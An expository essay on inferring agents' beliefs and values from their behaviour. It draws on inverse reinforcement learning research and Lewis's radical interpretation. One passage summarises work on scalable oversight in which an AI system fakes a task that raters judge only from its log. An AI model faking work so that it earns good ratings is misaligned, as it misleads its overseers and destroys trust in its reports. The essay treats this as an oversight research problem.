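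Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use simplicity for a related purpose, to compare describing a system as a device, which maps inputs directly to outputs, with describing it as an agent, which pursues a goal almost optimally. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, while a program that plays Go well is easier to describe by its goal. If only program length counts, describing an agent as a device adds at most a fixed number of bits. If running time also counts, the penalty for devices can become so large that everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest also making complicated goals less probable.

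### When only beliefs can vary

Now suppose that the planner must maximize expected total reward, and only its beliefs about the effects of its actions can vary. Each belief gives one planner. If the reward is 1 for carrying the umbrella this morning and 0 for everything else, now or later, every such planner carries it, whatever the belief. This rules out the planner that ignores rewards and the planner that always takes the worst action. The greedy planner is still possible, because an agent that thinks its actions don't affect the future takes the action with the highest immediate reward. But the second odd pair combines the greedy planner with a specially made reward function, which isn't available here because the reward function is fixed.

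The test works because its reward depends directly on an action. If rewards depend only on what happens later, a belief that actions change nothing can rationalize any policy, as the indifference prior did.

Many actions remain reachable even when rewards depend on both. Suppose an agent starts by choosing *x*, which pays *r*, or *y*, which pays 0, where *r* is positive. It then moves permanently to one of two states. One pays 1 at every later step, and the other always pays 0. The agent can believe anything about which action leads to which state. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by the discount factor γ, so the paying state is worth

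$$\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\dots=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

The best case for *y* is a belief that *y* leads to the paying state and *x* to the other one. Then *y* is worth γ/(1 − γ) and *x* is worth *r*, so *y* is reachable exactly when

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\ \ge\ r$$

This requires γ to be at least 1/2 when *r* = 1 and at least 0.9 when *r* = 9. The action *x* is always reachable, because the agent can believe that *x* leads to the rewarding state. The condition has the same form as the one for stealing the coat.

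Now let *r* = 1 and reverse every reward. The action *x* gives −1, and the state that used to give 1 gives −1 forever. Taking *y* is best if the agent believes it leads to the harmless state. Taking *x* is best if the agent believes that *x* leads to the harmless state and *y* to the other one, provided that γ/(1 − γ) ≥ 1, or equivalently γ ≥ 1/2. Under that condition, some belief makes each action optimal under both the reward function and its negative, so an observer learns nothing from the agent's first action about which of the two it has.

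With γ = 0, only *x* is reachable under the original rewards, and only *y* under the reversed ones. The same holds for every γ below 1/2, so when an agent cares this little about the future, we can tell from its choice which of the two rewards it has, whatever it believes will happen later.

A patient agent can prefer *y* under the original rewards even if it thinks *y* is only modestly more likely than *x* to lead to the rewarding state. At γ = 0.9, that state is worth 9, so *y* is the better choice if the difference in probability is at least 1/9, or about 11 percentage points. If the difference is smaller, *y* is the better choice under the reversed rewards. An observer who knew the agent's belief could therefore tell the two reward functions apart from its choice, unless the difference is exactly 1/9.

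A helper without that knowledge still faces the regret problem. Suppose the helper knows that *x* really leads to the state with the nonzero reward and *y* doesn't. Choosing *x* for the agent yields 10 under the original rewards and −10 under the reversed ones, while choosing *y* yields 0 under both. Either choice could have a regret of 10, and tossing a coin lowers the expected regret only to 5.

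Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which beliefs have the same effect. Alice has a hand that only one of Bob's 990 possible hands could beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want money and judge from the cards that she is almost certainly ahead, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he has the one better hand. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other in this situation, but Alice is rational under both explanations, which differ only in what she values and what she believes about Bob's cards.

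### Inferring mistaken beliefs

Some researchers have tried to infer values and mistakes together. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) considers someone who takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and ends up at a vegetarian cafe. This person may have wanted noodles and thought the shop was open, or they may have wanted to go to the cafe and avoided a shorter route because it passed a tempting donut store. The paper's model assigns a probability to each combination of preferences, beliefs and susceptibility to temptation.

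They modeled temptation by letting the agent discount the near future especially steeply. Such an agent takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. It might set out for the vegetarian cafe, pass a donut store on the way and give in. If the agent discounts at a constant rate instead, a change in its beliefs could explain the detour. It might see on the way that the cafe is full, or it might have wanted donuts all along and only then learned that a nearer branch was open.

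When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain such routes without telling them what the agent knew, the three kinds of explanation people rated most likely were the same as the model's. False beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation in both sets of ratings. In another experiment, an agent chose the donut store twice and the vegetarian cafe once. The model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the cafe, and 54% of the 50 participants thought so. With a margin of error of 7 percentage points, the participants' answers are also consistent with an even split.

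The observer's task is easier when the rewards are known. Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine studied this case in 2018 in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*. Their algorithm uses records of a person attempting tasks with known rewards. It assumes that the person is more likely to take an action when they expect more reward from it. It searches for the beliefs about the effects of actions that make the recorded behavior most likely.

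With only one task, this search can give a useless answer. If the person believes every action leads to the best possible next state, all actions seem equally good to them, so the belief fits anything they do. Recording several tasks helps because the best next state differs between tasks while the belief has to stay the same. The researchers also tried assuming that people expect only results that some available action could really produce, as when someone confuses two buttons.

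In simulations, the method recovered mistaken beliefs that the researchers had chosen in advance. One simulated agent ignored inertia, and the algorithm found exactly that mistake. Another had scrambled controls on a grid of 49 squares. Its beliefs were easier to recover when the scrambling was the same everywhere than when it varied from square to square.

The researchers then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Without help, the players crashed often. Their actions made more sense if they believed that the game ran more slowly than it did. The researchers used this belief to build an assistant. For each key press, the assistant worked out where the player would expect the lander to go in the slower game, and took whichever action came closest to that result in the real one. Players with the assistant landed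 successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less. They also rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| | without the assistant | with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| "I landed between the flags" | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| "I didn't crash" | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| "My intended actions were carried out" | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| actions per minute | 18 | 84 |

The results show that the inferred belief was useful, but they are weaker evidence that the players held it. Someone who knew exactly how fast the game ran but reacted too late might have made similar moves. The assistant also reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, which would help a slow player as well as a mistaken one. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may also understand the real physics but plan with a simplified version because the full one is too hard. Rawat and Rust note that there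 is still little work on distinguishing an inability to optimize from mistaken beliefs.

In a separate simulation, the researchers used the inferred beliefs to infer unknown rewards. A standard method that assumed correct beliefs learned the wrong rewards. Estimating rewards and beliefs together did better than chance, but much worse than first inferring the beliefs from tasks with known rewards.

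### Known rewards in recent work

Tennis is a convenient case because the server's reward is fairly obviously 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study by Axel Anderson, Rust and colleagues that used this reward to infer professional players' beliefs about how serve direction affects their chance of winning. The study attributes the players' suboptimal serving to distorted beliefs.

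Even with a known reward, the researchers had to restrict the possible beliefs. In a problem with 10 states and 3 actions, the observed frequencies of each action in each state give at most 20 independent numbers, while a complete belief about how each action leads from one state to another contains 270. Many beliefs can therefore fit the same behavior unless the observer assumes that the beliefs follow a simpler pattern.

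Another approach is to learn from examples how people's behavior relates to their rewards. Since behavior alone doesn't determine rewards, *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behavior on tasks whose rewards are known and training a model to infer rewards directly from behavior, without a separate model of the planner. This can work only if behavior relates to rewards in the same way on tasks where the rewards are unknown.

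*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats the beliefs of people who evaluate AI systems as part of the explanation for their ratings. Suppose a rater values a finished task at 1 and a faked one at 0, but sees only a log. After a clean log the rater thinks the task is 90% likely to be finished and gives it 0.9. After a messy log the figures are 40% and 0.4. Someone who knows these probabilities can recover the rater's values from two equations:

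$$0.9a+0.1b=0.9,\qquad 0.4a+0.6b=0.4$$

The only solution is *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. An observer who assumed the rater always knew what had happened could see a clean log from a faked task and conclude that the rater values faked work at 0.9. If both logs led the rater to the same probability, the two equations would be the same, and the ratings couldn't determine both *a* and *b*.

Bellot and colleagues also calculate what happens when the observer is slightly unsure of the reward. In their treatment example, the AI system's preference for the new treatment could range from −0.4 to 0.8 when the observer knew its utility exactly. The bounds widen to −0.64 and 0.82 if the system pursues its own idea of health and the observer knows only that it counts a good measured result as good at least 90% of the time. Without any known link between the measured result and the system's goal, the preference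 could be anything from −1 to 1.

### Assumptions that behavior can't supply

A natural objection to Armstrong and Mindermann is that some of their planners are absurd. Nobody thinks that a person who eats lunch every day wants to starve and keeps choosing the worst way to do it. If we assume that people are roughly rational and have the biases psychologists have documented, far fewer pairs of planner and reward remain.

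Armstrong and Mindermann agree that such assumptions help and hope that a few will be enough. But they argue that these assumptions are normative, because they specify what counts as a mistake. Two observers can predict everything the walker will ever do and still disagree about whether she wants to stay dry. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. People often agree about what others want, and from this they infer that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone.

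Evans and colleagues judge their model by whether it matches people's opinions about what the agent wanted, so their experiments depend on this agreement. They list finding a different standard as a priority for future work. Training on known rewards has a similar limit, because someone has to decide what the reward was. In Lunar Lander the instructions largely settle this, though a bored player might want to crash instead of land.

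Requiring the agent to maximize expected reward is an assumption of this kind. An observer who also fixes the reward and varies only the beliefs must attribute every action that lowers reward to a false belief or bad luck, and so cannot recognize an agent that knows the facts but plans badly.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that looking inside the agent might help. If Alice's decision procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above 50%, she seems to want money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is below 50%, she seems to want him to win. But this works only if the observer knows which part of the procedure represents the chance of winning, and the parts of Alice's brain aren't labeled.

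## Whether a belief chosen to fit is the agent's belief

Suppose Karl wants to stay dry but sees dark clouds and leaves his umbrella at home. An observer could explain this by saying that Karl thinks dark clouds bring dry weather. But if the only reason to attribute this belief to him is that it makes his choice optimal, the belief doesn't seem to explain much. If Karl had taken the umbrella, the observer could have attributed the opposite belief to him just as easily.

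Karl comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher David Lewis. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), Lewis asked what makes it true that a person has certain beliefs and desires, and proposed constraints that attributed beliefs must satisfy besides fitting the person's behavior.

### Karl and the two principles

Lewis supposes that we know every physical fact about Karl, including how his body moves, what light and sound reach him, and how he would have moved if things had been different. We have to work out from these facts what he believes, wants and means. Lewis used this setup to dramatize the question of how the physical facts determine the mental ones, and didn't intend it as a practical method.

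Two of his six constraints apply directly to beliefs and desires. One, the rationalization principle, requires that what Karl does at a given time has the highest expected utility of all his options, under the beliefs and desires we attribute to him. This is the same condition that puts a behavior in the reachable set.

The principle of charity requires that Karl believe and desire what he ought to. We judge this by our own standard, which Lewis defends by asking, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" Karl can still disagree with us, as long as some inductive method, a way of getting from evidence to beliefs, would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. Similarly, some common set of basic values should account for both our desires and Karl's.

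Suppose Karl has the utilities in the umbrella table, so leaving the umbrella is best if he thinks the chance of rain is 50% or less. Attributing a belief of 20% to him satisfies the rationalization principle. But suppose he has lived through 380 dark mornings, and it rained on 240 of them. If he started by considering every chance of rain on a dark morning equally likely, he should now put it at 241/382, or about 63%. To get down to even 50%, he would have had to start as if he had already seen 100 more dark mornings, all without rain. If we had started that way, a similar record would have left us unsure whether dark mornings are usually wet. Attributing the 20% belief to Karl therefore fails the test of charity.

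We can interpret Karl charitably and still think he is wrong. If he grew up under a volcano whose ash often darkened the sky without any rain, we would reason from his experience to the belief that dark skies are little evidence of rain.

An observer can't defend the 20% belief by adding that Karl thinks he remembers hundreds of dry, dark mornings, because charity depends on the mornings he actually lived through. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, describes a similar dispute about language. Hilary Putnam argued that any constraint on how to interpret a person's words is just more words to interpret. Lewis replied that the interpretation has to conform to the constraint itself, whether or not the person's own theory includes it.

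*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that, in one case it considers, anything Karl does would confirm both the rationalization principle and the principle of charity, so they wouldn't help us understand him. The objection to the rationalization principle is reasonable if we can choose Karl's beliefs and desires freely. The objection to charity is less convincing when we have a record of Karl's mornings that doesn't depend on what he does with his umbrella.

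The dogmatic prior is harder to exclude, because the agent never sees evidence against it. The principle of charity can rule it out only by limiting what people find plausible before they have any evidence. As Elliott points out in *Radical Misinterpretation*, Lewis later said explicitly that common sense sets such limits. These limits are among the assumptions that an observer can't infer from behavior alone, according to Armstrong and Mindermann's no-free-lunch theorem.

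### Do the constraints single out one interpretation?

Lewis accepted that Karl's beliefs and desires might sometimes be indeterminate. If no interpretation satisfies every constraint perfectly, several compromises may be equally good, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he didn't believe two substantially different interpretations could both be perfect. If someone proved they could, he wrote, this would only show that we hadn't found all the constraints. That makes his position hard to refute, but also means he hadn't shown that the constraints he listed were enough.

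Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, argue that beliefs chosen to fit an agent's behavior aren't the agent's beliefs. They assume that there is a fact about what an agent, Karla, believes, and that the physical facts and the constraints on interpretation must together determine it. They also argue that an interpreter can't begin with the principle of charity, because applying it requires knowing what Karla's evidence means to her and what she believed beforehand. The interpreter must therefore start from her behavior, infer her preferences, and use a representation theorem to find her beliefs and desires. They argue that every existing theorem either is compatible with too many sets of beliefs, requires too much of Karla, or needs information that the physical facts don't provide.

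Jeffrey's theory has the first problem. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson compare two propositions about Karla. In both she has a successful career, but in the first it also snows in London in December 2020, and in the second it snows in Copenhagen that month. Suppose she gives the first a probability of 20% and a utility of 3, and the second a probability of 30% and a utility of 1, where a proposition that is certain to be true has a utility of 0. Setting *a* = *d* = 1, *b* = 0 and *c* = 1/2 in Bolker's formula changes the probabilities to 50% and 45%. As long as nothing she ranks has a utility of −2 or less, all her preferences stay the same, but she now considers the London proposition more likely.

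This reversal occurs only if the two utilities differ, since the formula multiplies the probabilities of equally valued propositions by the same number. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson don't mention this condition, but their argument needs only one reversal. An observer who already knew the utilities of all the propositions wouldn't have the problem. If at least three of those utilities differ, no change in the probabilities would preserve both the ranking and the utilities. But the interpreter is supposed to work out Karla's utilities too.

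Savage's theory demands too much of Karla because it requires her to rank impossible acts. Even Gaifman and Liu's version, which has only two constant acts, requires her to consider an act that has the same consequence whether a meteorite kills everyone or humanity survives for another 200,000 years.

Other theorists have added information to Jeffrey's theory to pin down the probabilities. James Joyce adds facts about which propositions Karla considers more likely, but those facts are part of what the interpreter wants to find out. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals, such as "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" and "if it's beef, there will be beer". The interpreter can offer Karla chicken with wine or beef with beer, but it is hard to see what choice would reveal which conditional she would rather have true.

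Elliott replies that Lewis never proposed this procedure. Lewis's theory doesn't require Karla's preferences alone to determine her beliefs, so it doesn't need the strong conditions of a representation theorem. If several beliefs fit her preferences, her evidence and the limits on reasonable priors can help decide between them. For example, years of weather reports showing more snow in Copenhagen would count against the 50% and 45%.

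Elliott also holds that the interpreter can work out Karla's beliefs and what her evidence means to her together, without having to settle the meaning of the evidence first. If round things usually cause a certain state of her brain, that state may be the experience of seeing something round, but only if it also leads to the beliefs and behavior expected of someone who has seen something round.

An interpreter also can't infer preferences from choices alone. In Elliott's example, Karl is cycling toward someone who is riding in the wrong lane. He would most like to change lanes, but failing that, he would rather continue and let the other rider go around him than stop. To check whether he prefers continuing to stopping, an observer might take away the option of changing lanes and see what he does. But if Karl discovers that he can't change lanes, he may suspect that the other cyclist can't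 either, and stop. His choice would then reflect a new belief, even though he originally preferred to continue.

These replies show that Lewis's theory doesn't depend on any one representation theorem, but not that all his constraints together single out one interpretation. Elliott himself says that Lewis only sketched the constraints and expected common sense to leave unusual cases undecided.

### Two Karls and an emerald

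In *Representation and Rationality*, Buchanan and Dogramaci object to the idea that Karl's beliefs and desires are whichever ones would make him most rational, given his sensory evidence and how he is disposed to act. They pose a dilemma about whether a body of evidence can ever permit more than one reasonable belief.

Suppose Karl has found a couple of green emeralds in a quarry, and it would be reasonable for him either to expect the next one to be green or to remain unsure. Buchanan and Dogramaci imagine two versions of Karl, who both like green and blue emeralds equally and both go looking for the next one. The first expects it to be green, while the second is unsure and looks partly because it might be blue. If the two have the same evidence and would act the same way in every relevant situation, neither their evidence nor their actions can explain why their beliefs differ.

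But two such people probably couldn't act alike in every situation if their utilities are the same. Suppose the first thinks there is a 90% chance that the emerald is green, the second thinks there is a 60% chance, and each can choose between a prize if it is green and a known 75% chance of the same prize. If the prize is worth the same to them whatever the emerald's color, the first should bet on green and the second should take the known chance. Buchanan and Dogramaci allow the interpreter to consider what Karl would do if he saw an ice cream, so his response to a bet seems relevant too. They also argue more generally that rational action rules out only combinations of beliefs and desires. An interpreter who doesn't know Karl's desires can therefore pair either belief with desires that make his actions rational.

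Suppose the evidence permits only one set of beliefs. The interpreter can attribute those beliefs to Karl and then choose whatever desires make his actions best. If Karl leaves his umbrella at home while putting the chance of rain at 63%, for example, the interpreter can say that he likes getting wet. Karl will then be perfectly rational, or very nearly so, whatever he does, which Buchanan and Dogramaci consider absurd.

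This last step isn't available if we already know Karl's values. With the utilities in the umbrella table and a 63% chance of rain, he should carry the umbrella, so leaving it behind is a mistake. We could also restrict the desires an interpreter may attribute. Lewis thought a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible. Buchanan and Dogramaci answer that few desires, if any, are unintelligible, and that a taste for green or blue gems is too arbitrary for rationality to settle.

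Elliott replies that Lewis didn't think the correct interpretation makes a person as rational as possible. We ordinarily expect people to be only fairly rational, so an interpretation that leaves no room for error fits common sense badly. This helps with the objection that Karl would always come out perfectly rational, but it helps less with the two Karls, because a looser standard usually allows more interpretations. But Lewis also thought beliefs are inner states with causes and effects, so the two Karls could differ inside even if they behaved identically.

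### Holding tastes fixed as a method

Economists have also tried to explain behavior by holding values fixed. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people. They argued that economists should explain differences in behavior by differences in prices and incomes, broadly understood, rather than by differences in tastes. They acknowledged that this assumption couldn't be proved directly and asked readers to judge it by how much it helped to explain.

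For example, people who hear a lot of good music often come to want more of it. Stigler and Becker explain this by skill. If an hour of listening gives a beginner one unit of enjoyment and an experienced listener two, the experienced listener needs half as much time for each unit, so they seek more enjoyment from music. Past heroin use instead reduces the euphoria from each dose. Suppose a dose first yields 10 units of euphoria and later only 5. A user who cuts back from 10 units to 8 now needs 1.6 doses instead of one, so their heroin use rises while their tastes stay the same.

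These explanations vary skills and prices instead of beliefs, but they raise the same worry that the factor was chosen to fit. Hodgson (2012), in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, argues that utility maximization can be made to fit any behavior. A diner who orders steak on one visit and fish on the next may have been disappointed by the steak or seen a television report about mad cow disease. No two choices take place in exactly the same conditions, so if utility can depend on anything in the diner's surroundings, a fixed utility function can always accommodate both orders. Hodgson adds that the theory is unfalsifiable but not true by definition, since people might not be maximizing anything.

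The charge doesn't apply if the observer also specifies what the utility depends on and what each option yields, because then no belief about the state can rationalize a strictly dominated choice. Hodgson says Becker's predictions come from additional assumptions of this kind. Stigler and Becker, for example, use assumptions about how past use affects skill to make a falsifiable prediction that a tax will reduce addicts' consumption relatively little for goods like heroin and relatively more for goods like music.

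Their claim that tastes are similar between people is also hard to test. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (2014), which takes its title from their paper, reports an experiment that randomly changed people's opportunities and measured their attitudes to risk, competitiveness and confidence. The experiment found considerable differences between people at any one time. Stigler and Becker could attribute these differences to past experience, but they would need evidence of that experience other than the differences it is supposed to explain. Charity similarly requires evidence of Karl's beliefs besides the choice they rationalize.

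### Having a belief and acting as if one had it

Three claims about Karl are easy to confuse:

| claim | what would count against it |
|---|---|
| some belief would make his choice optimal | another option is better in every state |
| he acts as if he held that belief | he brings in his laundry when the sky darkens |
| he holds that belief | he has seen many wet, dark mornings and sincerely says that dark clouds bring rain |

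The theorems about reachable sets show only that some belief would make a behavior optimal. Expecting dry weather makes it optimal for Karl to leave his umbrella at home, but if he also hurries to bring in his laundry, he isn't acting as if he expected dry weather. An observer who looked only at the choice the belief was meant to explain would miss this.

Someone who consistently acts as if they held a belief may not hold it. The Lunar Lander players who seemed to think the game ran slowly may have just reacted too late. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know what the players thought, though not, as Hattiangadi and Stefánsson note, to economists who treat probabilities only as a way of representing choices.

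A person can also hold a belief without acting as if they did. Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers*, compares this to a defective calculator. In normal calculators of the same model, a certain hardware state stores a particular number in register 17. If the defective calculator is in that state, it has stored the number too, even if the defect prevents the state from having its usual effects. Similarly, Karl may believe that he is a fool because he is in the state that usually plays the role of that belief in other people, even though his behavior doesn't suggest it.

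What Karl has perceived is one kind of evidence about what he believes. An observer can check whether he was facing the window when the clouds gathered, or show him a reliable forecast and see what he does. A forecast of rain should change his mind if he left the umbrella because he expected dry weather, but it may make no difference if he left it out of habit. Elliott stresses that it also matters how a person would respond to evidence they never receive. Karl may be afraid of clowns even if he never meets one, because he would run if he did.

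The observer can also ask Karl what he believes. Lewis held that what Karl could be made to say should normally express what he firmly believes, unless he has a reason for deception or secrecy. Speech is also behavior, so an observer determined to defend an odd belief could always claim that Karl is lying, but would then have to attribute a motive for the lie. The observer also can't freely choose what Karl's words mean, because the meanings have to fit how Karl and the people he talks to use the words.

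Finally, we can consider Karl's internal states. Looking inside Alice, the poker player, didn't seem to help if nobody knew which part of her brain represented her chance of winning. Lewis suggests comparing her with other people. If some state usually occurs in players who have seen that their cards are strong, and usually leads those who want money to bet, it probably represents a high chance of winning. Finding Alice in that state when she calls would suggest that she expects to win and wants the money. The comparison works only if people's brains are similar enough. Lewis concedes that they might differ so much that we would have to interpret each person separately, using only the states that person is in or might have been in.
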